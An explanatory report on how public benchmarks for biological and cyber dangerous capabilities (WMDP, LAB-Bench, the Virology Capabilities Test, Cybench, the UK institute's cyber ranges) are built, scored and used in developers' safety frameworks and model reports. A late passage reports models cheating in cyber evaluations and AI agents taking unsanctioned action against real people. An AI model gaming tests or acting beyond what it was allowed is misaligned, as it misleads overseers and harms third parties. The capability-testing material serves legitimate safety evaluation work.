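# How public benchmarks shape which AI risks developers test and report

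## Who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and how the results are published

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. A tester might check whether a model can troubleshoot a failed virology experiment or break into a computer network without help. Developers sort these tests by risk domain, a class of harm such as biological weapons or cyberattack. They publish the results in a model report, which most call a model card or system card.

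Universities and nonprofits write many of the benchmarks used to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models. Developers run some of these benchmarks and publish the scores. The people who write the benchmarks hold no official position, and it is not obvious how much say they have gained over which dangers developers look for and report.

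### Four kinds of tester

Developers test their own models and have access to everything, including unfinished versions. They can also run a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model knows. Developers also decide what to publish, and their choices differ widely. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biology testing of eight developers for the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic had described ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had described four for o3 and o4-mini. As of June 2025, they found no published biology evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

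Government institutes get partial access to AI models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In a few trial arrangements, such institutes have seen material that no customer sees, such as internal documentation or the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts this access among the deepest outsiders have had. But participation is voluntary, and what an institute sees and how much of it reaches the public depend on its agreement with the developer.

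Specialist firms and nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, test models under contract. The developer gives them access, usually before release and on terms that are mostly confidential. Brundage and colleagues report that the testers rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes only days. Publication varies a lot. Google DeepMind typically does not name its outside testers. OpenAI's arrangement with SecureBio, by contrast, allowed SecureBio to publish its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which gives benchmark scores, describes the method, and covers a helpful-only version as well as the launch candidate.

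Finally, benchmark builders have the same access as any paying customer. They can test a released model without permission and publish whatever they find, though they limit what they release of their own questions, because a good enough test of weapon-making knowledge could itself be dangerous. This access doesn't cover unreleased models or models that don't refuse harmful requests. One organisation can hold two of these roles. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, and it also tests unreleased models under agreement.

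### What goes into a score

LAB-Bench, a benchmark from the nonprofit FutureHouse, is typical of the format. In one part, the model has to spot errors that the builders inserted into published laboratory protocols. Every model gets the same questions, and a computer can mark the answers.

Benchmark developers concerned about weapons don't want to publish questions on how to make smallpox, so they use hazard-proxy benchmarks, which test knowledge or skills close to a dangerous activity without asking for the activity itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts biology knowledge into bands, from harmless facts, such as that mitochondria power the cell, to instructions for making smallpox. Its biology questions come from the band in between, which covers expert virology such as methods for reconstructing a virus.

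A model's score on such a test means little without a human baseline, the score that people, usually experts, get on the same questions. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post about the Virology Capabilities Test, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, nearly double the 22.1% average of expert virologists, who had internet access and answered questions from their own specialities.

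Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, but not the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer can still accurately report a model's score on a saturated benchmark, but the score is almost no help in judging whether that model is more capable than the last one.

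Elicitation is the term that causes the most trouble. It means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing time that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. In the tests of autonomous action in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, with a budget of roughly $1,000 of computing per try. A tester who allowed only one try on a small budget would record a lower score for the same model. SecureBio likewise specifies that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test without the Codex harness, the software OpenAI puts around its models for coding work. Because a benchmark score depends on the set-up, readers need to know which set-up the tester used.

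### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such policies in December 2025. Nine contain thresholds, which are scores or capability levels at which the framework requires a response. Most thresholds describe in words what a model could help a person do. METR singles out xAI and Magic as exceptions because their policies rely heavily on benchmark numbers.

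One of Anthropic's ten biology evaluations of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, tested how much the model helped people plan, on paper, how to acquire a bioweapon, compared with using the internet alone. The internet-only baseline was 25%, and Anthropic's model report set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the baseline. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. The report gave neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme, so outside readers could not tell whether 125% was a possible score, or what the trial and its threshold meant.

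Anthropic then assessed this result, along with the others, under its framework. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and deploy it. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had done so. It therefore switched on the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, which in the policy's original version meant tighter security against theft of the model and stronger measures against misuse. The decision involved a good deal of judgement and did not follow from any single score. Ho and Berg thought the precaution largely justified, even though in their view the existing tests gave no strong evidence that a language model could enable an amateur to build such a weapon.

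Other frameworks tie deployment decisions more closely to a rating. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company could deploy a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was rated "medium" or below on a four-step scale. That rating still depended on interpreting the results of many tests. These rules also keep changing. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from April 2026 provides for separate Risk Reports and for outside reviewers.

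Developers mostly use public benchmarks early in this process. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer can begin by comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, it may need no further testing. If it scores higher and might be near a threshold, the developer moves to more expensive tests. Some check whether the model removes a particular obstacle that experts think holds attackers back. Others have novices carry out a simulated part of an attack with and without the model. The Forum named LAB-Bench and WMDP as common benchmarks for biology at the time. By Ho and Berg's count, question-and-answer benchmarks, public and private, made up around 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's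 and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

### Where benchmark builders could have influence

A benchmark could change this process in several places, and evidence of influence at one of them is not evidence about the others.

A public benchmark could change whether a developer reports on a risk domain at all. Evidence for this would be a domain that appears in frameworks and model reports only after someone has published a benchmark for it.

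A public benchmark could change what a developer measures within a domain it already covers. A biology benchmark can test textbook knowledge about pathogens or troubleshooting in the lab, and a model may look alarming on one and ordinary on the other. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, so a developer's choice among the three affects what its readers believe.

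Only the owner of a private test can interpret its score, but if two companies report scores on the same public benchmark, outsiders could at least begin to compare their models.

### Which came first

Anthropic and OpenAI had both named the risk domains they report on before the main hazard-proxy benchmarks appeared, so those benchmarks cannot explain the companies' initial choice of domains.

| Date | What appeared | What it covered |
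|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first framework | CBRN weapons, cyber threats, autonomy and replication |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI's statement for the UK AI Safety Summit | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, autonomous replication |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy |
| March 2024 | WMDP | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity |
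| July 2024 | LAB-Bench | General biology research |
| August 2024 | Cybench | Cybersecurity |
| April 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory virology |

WMDP came out about six months after Anthropic's policy, so it cannot be the reason Anthropic listed biology. The paper suggests that the influence ran the other way. Li and colleagues cite the Anthropic and OpenAI documents among existing efforts to measure these hazards, but complain that the tests behind them are private and cover too few routes to harm. They took the domains more or less as given and offered a different way to measure the hazards.

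The developers' stated reasons for their lists do not involve benchmarks either. OpenAI described its categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. Anthropic started with biological weapons and was working out with biosecurity experts which threats and capabilities to look for. It developed its autonomous replication tests in consultation with Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR. These outsiders influenced Anthropic's work, possibly a lot, through advice and collaboration rather than public benchmark scores.

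This chronology covers only two companies. The other ten frameworks in METR's survey came later, when WMDP already existed, so the dates alone cannot rule out that it influenced them. Still, it seems likelier that they imitated the first two, helped by the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. All twelve frameworks except Cohere's list biological or CBRN weapons. Newcomers cover much the same risks. For example, the safety chapter of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on that company's first open-weight model, has sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence.

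Developers can also stop tracking a domain. Persuasion was one of OpenAI's four tracked categories in 2023. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI removed it in the 2025 revision and now handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations. The company also downgraded nuclear and radiological risks to a research category. It now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

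### Why the tests spread without anyone choosing them

No one appointed benchmark builders as evaluators, partly because no such post existed. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation programme for outside auditors of AI companies. Writing a benchmark takes money and expert time but no licence, and a developer can use one without an agreement with its author, at least when the questions are public.

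Running a public benchmark is also cheap for the developer. WMDP's builders spent more than $200,000 writing it, according to Li and colleagues, but a developer needs only some computing time to run it. A trial with human participants requires recruits, expert graders and weeks of work, and the developer may want to repeat it for the next model a few months later.

A public benchmark is also easy to cite. Its method is already published, so a model report can give the score in one line and a sceptical reader can look up the rest. With a private test of weapons knowledge, developers have to consider whether each additional detail is safe to publish. Developers also receive some tests directly. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores, quotes Anthropic's model report for Claude Opus 4.5 as describing the Virology Capabilities Test as "shared across major labs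 via the Frontier Model Forum".

Benchmarks probably appeal to people outside the companies mainly because they allow comparison. Ho and Berg call them the only type of evaluation whose results are easy to compare numerically across developers and over time. These comparisons are rough, however, because developers may run and score the same benchmark inconsistently, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that none of the recent reports it examined did well at listing elicitation conditions in detail. Without those details, a ten-point gap between two companies could come from the models or from the test set-ups. SecureBio partly addresses this problem with a public dashboard of its own results, which covers models from nine companies over more than three years.

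## How the main biology benchmarks were built

Ho and Berg found that the public biology benchmarks developers used most were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. The Center for AI Safety and its partners built WMDP to help researchers remove dangerous knowledge from models. FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to measure progress toward automating biology research. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether a model could help a virologist whose experiment had failed. Those aims largely determined what went into each test, and therefore what a developer measures when it reports one of these scores under the heading of biological risk.

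### WMDP: knowledge for models to forget

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, brought together a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners to write the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The consortium began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attack might proceed. In biology, the steps run from planning an attack, through designing, building and testing a pathogen, to releasing it. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about knowledge an attacker might need at these steps, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The biology questions cover topics such as the history of bioweapons, research that makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent, and the viral vectors used in gene therapy.

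WMDP is a hazard-proxy benchmark, so its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. The team deleted questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts rechecked every question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay. Outside lawyers helped the team check the benchmark against US export controls.

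Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions, kept them private, and used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, had similar accuracy on both sets. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether either set predicts what a person could do with a model's help.

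Every WMDP question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The first release had 4,157 questions, which Li and colleagues later reduced to 3,668. The version in Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-to-run tests, uses the smaller set. It has 1,273 questions about biology, 408 about chemistry and 1,987 about cybersecurity. More than half of the benchmark is not about biology, and developers usually report scores for each subject separately.

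Li and colleagues gave no human baseline, so Ho and Berg took theirs from later work by other researchers. GPT-4 answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 59.7% in chemistry and 51.8% in cybersecurity. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four more recent models scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on the smaller biology set. The two sets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-4's score had already left little room for improvement.

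Li and colleagues intended only a low WMDP score to be reassuring. A model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. GPT-4 already scored above 80% in biology, so the test could not provide that reassurance about the strongest models.

WMDP's questions were also designed to test "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model so that nobody can extract it, even by bypassing the model's refusal training. Researchers run WMDP before and after unlearning. If the unlearning works, the WMDP score falls to about 25% while scores on general tests stay the same.

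Li and colleagues tried this with their own method, CUT, a short round of extra training with two parts. On text about dangerous topics, the training pushes the model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows when a prompt describes it as a novice rather than an expert. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the training penalises any change from the original model. Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

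However, Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's own virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the treatment also removed introductory virology that a student might need. Anyone who could retrain the model could also easily undo the protection. In a test on a related model, further training on cybersecurity text restored the cybersecurity knowledge that CUT had removed. Li and colleagues therefore recommended unlearning for models that stay on the developer's servers, not as a safeguard for models that anyone can download.

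Li and colleagues expected researchers to erase whatever WMDP covered from their models, so they favoured knowledge that is mainly useful for attack. Erasing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, would harm legitimate users. Ho and Berg suspect that the focus on unlearning also explains why many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than a laboratory task. Li and colleagues also hoped to influence policy, and suggested that a score above some threshold could trigger closer examination, such as having biosecurity experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model.

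### LAB-Bench: a test of research assistants

In *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) announced the benchmark for FutureHouse as a way to measure progress towards automating scientific research. It was not based on a weapons threat model. FutureHouse developed its process for building the questions internally, with support from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Rodriques describes no screening for hazardous content. FutureHouse withheld 20% of the questions to detect models that had trained on the published ones.

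The benchmark has 2,457 questions in eight categories, according to its announcement. Some require the model to find information in scientific papers, their supplementary files or databases. Others involve reading figures and tables, working with DNA sequences, or finding the fault in a laboratory protocol. The hardest are 41 "Cloning Scenarios", multi-step problems in molecular biology that Rodriques expected to take a trained biologist at least ten minutes each.

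All the questions are multiple choice, because FutureHouse did not trust AI models to mark written answers reliably in most categories. Models may decline to answer, so FutureHouse looked at precision, the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. Rodriques himself pointed out that some models beat chance on this measure in the Cloning Scenarios by skipping the hard questions and guessing on the easier ones, though they could not work out any of the answers.

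In July 2024, humans did much better than the available models on every task, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on precision in reading tables. The comparison favoured the humans in some categories, because they could use any tools except AI chatbots, while the models had none. The models therefore could not search the databases that some questions required. But models also did badly on figures and protocols, which require no tools, and nearly all of them scored close to chance on figures.

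The human baseline was weakest on the Cloning Scenarios. The questions were so laborious that the evaluators often didn't think them worth their time, so Rodriques warned that the baseline might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) repeated the warning in *LABBench2* when they noted that models had since passed the baseline. When a developer reports that its model beats humans on Cloning Scenarios, the result partly reflects the evaluators' lack of interest in the questions.

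Developers turned LAB-Bench into a risk measure by including it in their biology safety testing. Anthropic ran four of its categories for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI adapted the protocol questions so that the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Rodriques argued that matching humans on all the categories was necessary, though not sufficient, for an AI system to be a valuable scientific collaborator. The benchmark is a plausible measure of risk because a system that helps biologists in general would presumably also help one with bad intentions.

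But the developers supplied that reasoning and chose the categories, and OpenAI also chose the format. FutureHouse supplied convenient questions about practical biology and apparently had little say in what the scores would mean for safety. Supplying questions is a weaker kind of influence than persuading a company that a particular danger deserves attention.

Staff at FutureHouse and the company Edison Scientific have since written a successor with more than 1,900 tasks. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that the original made concessions to simplify grading and to suit the weaker models of 2024. In the new protocol questions, contracted experts insert an error that would clearly ruin the result, and the model must identify it in its own words. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new tasks than on the old ones. Its developers still present the successor as a benchmark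 for useful scientific work.

### The Virology Capabilities Test: what went wrong in the experiment

SecureBio set out to test tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers pick up from colleagues and rarely write down. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Each had done at least one year of graduate-level research, and the average was just under six years. SecureBio recruited them by email and by talking to dozens of virologists at a conference, where the project was easier to explain.

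Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio discarded those they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

The test covers virology methods that could be misused and others closely related to them. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining techniques are all standard, and researchers use them every day for beneficial work. SecureBio therefore says that the test measures whether a model can give advice that normally takes years of training to give, rather than hazardousness as such. The same ability would apply to benign and dangerous methods.

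SecureBio's human baseline was more careful than those of the other two benchmarks. The experts averaged 22.1% on questions in areas that each of them had named as a speciality, whereas o3 scored 43.8% on all 322 questions, so the two averages cover different mixes of questions. SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert was given, which is fairer, and o3 beat 94% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% overall and ranked at the 81st percentile of experts. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and ranked at the 75th.

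SecureBio also tested older models. The first to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. The public had therefore been using a model with this ability for fourteen months before the benchmark came out.

Virologists did badly on questions from their own field. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models learn from text by many specialists, so they may reproduce the consensus better than any one specialist can. SecureBio also found a few cases in which several models consistently disagreed with the key. Some of those could be errors in the key, but once models outperform the experts who write a test, there is no obvious way to tell whether the key or the models are right.

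### Why 43.8% is a high score

The Virology Capabilities Test has harder questions and much stricter marking than WMDP, which helps explain why o3 scored 43.8% on it while GPT-4 scored 81.6% on WMDP. Testers can run the virology test in several formats, and SecureBio recommends "multiple response", the format it used for the human baseline. To get any credit for a question, the model must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones.

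Suppose a question has five statements, each true or false. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, compared with 1 in 4 on a WMDP question. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get all five right about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), if the errors are independent. The number five is only illustrative, and these chances fall quickly as statements are added.

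| Statements in the list | Chance of guessing them all | Score for someone right on 80% of statements |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 41% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 33% |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 26% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 17% |

By the same arithmetic, with five statements per question, the experts' 22.1% would correspond to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to about 85%. An 11-point advantage on individual statements could therefore nearly double the score. Errors probably aren't independent, because someone who misunderstands an experiment will tend to get several statements wrong at once. That clustering raises the share of perfect answers, so the person who is right on 80% of statements would score between 33% and 80%.

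On WMDP, guessing flatters the model instead. A model that knew three-quarters of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 81%.

Ho and Berg note that models scored higher on the ordinary multiple-choice and written-answer versions of the virology test than on the multiple-response version. If a developer compared a score from one of the easier formats with the experts' 22.1%, the model's lead would look larger than it was.

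Anthropic's model report for Claude 4 described the virology test as saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was still 43.8%. On a test this hard, a model can outscore the experts and still have a lot of room to improve.

### What each benchmark leaves out

The models of 2024 would have looked much more or less capable depending on the test. GPT-4 answered most WMDP questions correctly. Models available in July 2024 were far behind humans on nearly all of LAB-Bench. SecureBio later found that Gemini 1.5 Pro was already better than the median virologist at troubleshooting.

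WMDP measures biological risk by testing factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, uses it to measure that knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have memorised facts from the open-access papers behind many of the questions. The test also can't show whether a model would give an attacker its knowledge in a helpful form when they needed it.

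LAB-Bench's protocol questions measure how carefully a model reads laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg object that the builders inserted the errors in these protocols themselves, and that it is unclear how closely the errors resemble mistakes people really make. An attacker could also look up the correct protocol, since the originals are public. The other categories are even less related to weapons because they concern biology research in general.

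The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to what would worry a biosecurity expert, but its questions begin at a late stage, when the person asking has already run an experiment and can describe what happened. SecureBio partly accepts the objection that anyone able to ask such a question must already have considerable expertise, but answers that manuals, tutorials and the AI models themselves can bring a beginner to the stage of getting stuck. That is plausible, though a test written around experts' problems doesn't show how many beginners would get there.

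None of the three benchmarks tests whether anyone can do the physical work or obtain the equipment. Li and colleagues anticipated the objection that these are the real obstacles to making a weapon. They replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower the obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. They also argued that knowledge of more dangerous pathogens raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. It is difficult to avoid relying on intuition when judging which obstacle matters most, and a multiple-choice test cannot settle the question.

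Some benchmark questions also stop being useful sooner than others. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how well each question separates stronger from weaker candidates. They found that many tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative, but that a harder group still distinguishes between models. Models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers expect to matter for real-world risk.

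## Cybersecurity benchmarks and what replaced them

Hacking is easier to test directly than building a biological weapon. A tester can give the model a command line and see whether it can break into a spare computer set up with a weakness. WMDP's cybersecurity questions are multiple choice, but most of the cyber tests that developers have reported since WMDP require the model to carry out tasks.

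### Hacking competitions as a test

Cybench, which a Stanford group released in August 2024, became one of the most widely used of these tests. It contains 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). In these contests, teams find and exploit a weakness in a program or website to retrieve a secret string of text, the flag. A computer can check the flag, so a model scores 1 or 0 on each task.

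The tasks cover six subjects that are standard in such competitions, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The model gets a short description, some files and a Linux machine with common security tools. It writes a command, receives the output, and writes another, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks from 2022 to 2024 so that the solutions were less likely to be in the models' training data.

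Competition organisers usually assign points to a task in advance, based on a guess about its difficulty. Zhang and colleagues instead used the time the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Although these times come from the fastest team, not a typical one, and aren't strictly comparable across competitions, they are based on actual human performance.

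Most of the tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so the group also wrote subtasks, a series of questions that lead towards the flag. An early one might be which file contains the fault. A tester can then report how many tasks the model solves alone, how many it solves with the questions as a guide, and what share of the questions it answers correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best without guidance, solving seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%). OpenAI's o1-preview solved only four but answered the largest share of the subtask questions, 46.8%. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded, so human solve time predicted difficulty for models very well. With the subtasks as a guide, GPT-4o solved one task that had taken people 52 minutes.

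The test set-up affected scores even in this first trial. When Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts and changed how the model controlled the computer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, but GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%.

Unlike WMDP's builders, Zhang and colleagues published everything, including the tasks and the software that let models attempt them. They acknowledged that criminals could also use the material, but thought the added risk was small because similar tools were already public. They also argued that governments needed evidence others could check. They noted that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested models on competition tasks, but that nobody else could readily run those test suites.

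### From 17.5% to 100% in eighteen months

Anthropic's 2025 model report for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists Cybench at the end of its cyber section, after Anthropic's own challenges in web security, cryptography, exploitation, reverse engineering and networks. Anthropic's February 2026 report for Claude Opus 4.6 keeps this order and adds an assessment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the testing firm Irregular, calls Cybench a commonly used industry benchmark and presents Cybench scores beside results from Irregular's own private challenges.

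The government institutes also started with public competition challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI adapted these challenges before building its own simulated networks. Ghanem considered them unrealistic, too simple for advanced models, and a poor representation of how defenders monitor a network.

Scores on Cybench soon approached the maximum. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model report for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the company's scores as 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure problems, so these scores aren't quite comparable with the Stanford group's. In the Mythos report, from April 2026, Anthropic said that Cybench was no longer informative enough about what the strongest models can do.

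It had apparently reached that view two months earlier. AI World quotes the Opus 4.6 report as calling the benchmark saturated and "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". AI World describes Opus 4.6's 100% score as success within thirty tries at each task, while *Section 3* describes it as success on a single try. Success on a single try would be much more impressive, but in either case the benchmark could not show further improvement.

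The security company Armadin had given up on public tests sooner. Its co-founder, David Slater, told Axios that by the last quarter of 2025 the company had concluded that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless" (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so Slater has a commercial reason to say this, but Anthropic's scores from the same period largely support his claim.

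### Public tests with real software

Universities responded with benchmarks based on software in real use. The largest is CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,507 tasks, each based on a previously discovered vulnerability in an open-source program. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* describes the usual setting, in which the model receives the unpatched code and some information about the vulnerable component, and has to produce an input that triggers the vulnerability.

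Tech Jack Solutions compiled the published scores and lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 65% for Sonnet 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview attempted all 1,507 tasks once each. The benchmark's original paper used a sample of 300 tasks, so its results aren't directly comparable with these scores. The security company depthfirst already considers this setting saturated, since a benchmark can stop being informative before any model reaches 100%.

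CyberGym is more realistic than a competition puzzle because nobody designed its flaws to be found. But the model is still told that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, and the flaws are public, so its training data may include the answers. Two other university benchmarks also use real flaws. CVE-Bench, from Illinois, draws on a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and BountyBench, from Stanford, uses flaws that companies had paid people for reporting.

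Newer benchmarks are also becoming saturated. Howroyd (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Security Implications* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

A benchmark made of separate tasks can't show whether a model could move from one machine to the next, as a real intruder must. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from AISI, describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that runs from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

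The range gives partial credit, as Cybench's subtasks do, but without prompting the model along the way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and testers record how many milestones a model reaches. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

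AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, on each attempt. The limits in the first Cybench trial allowed most models no more than about 120,000 tokens per task. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, so even with this budget the test probably understated what the model could do.

The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. By May 2026 the range was already becoming less useful for telling models apart. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten. GPT-5.5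 finished The Last Ones three times. Both models succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks in AISI's separate suite of narrower challenges. These tests became saturated even though AISI keeps them under its own control.

Developers' reports now include some of these results. In *It was in the system card*, the blogger onyxdigital notes that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeats AISI's findings on three ranges word for word. Anthropic had given AISI an early version of the model to test. Readers of that report therefore get an outside body's description instead of a score they could reproduce.

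Testing more capable models under more realistic conditions has also caused problems. According to AISI's list of publications, the institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a recorded success doesn't by itself show that the model did the intended work. During another routine evaluation that summer, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, a problem that static questions about hacking never posed.

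AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, ran without internet access. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a route through it. AISI designed it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the work took five months and that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

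AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. Their results differ only in speed and cost. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

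AISI attached many caveats to the result. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody monitoring it. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The next version will correct this by testing separately from outside and inside the network. The National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, although it thought the newest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks on their own.

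### Irregular's benchmark of real systems

Irregular, which tests unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, introduced its own benchmark in June 2026. Its paper, *FrontierCyber*, describes tests on real phones, databases and other systems with their normal defences in place. The model is given a fixed goal, such as reaching protected data, but no hint about which weakness to use, and there may be no known weakness. A model that succeeds finds a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag competition.

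The first human team's solve time can't be used to measure the difficulty of a problem that no human has solved, so Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as how much scrutiny the software has already had. It checks these predictions against models' results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for 226 challenges, of which GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

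| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
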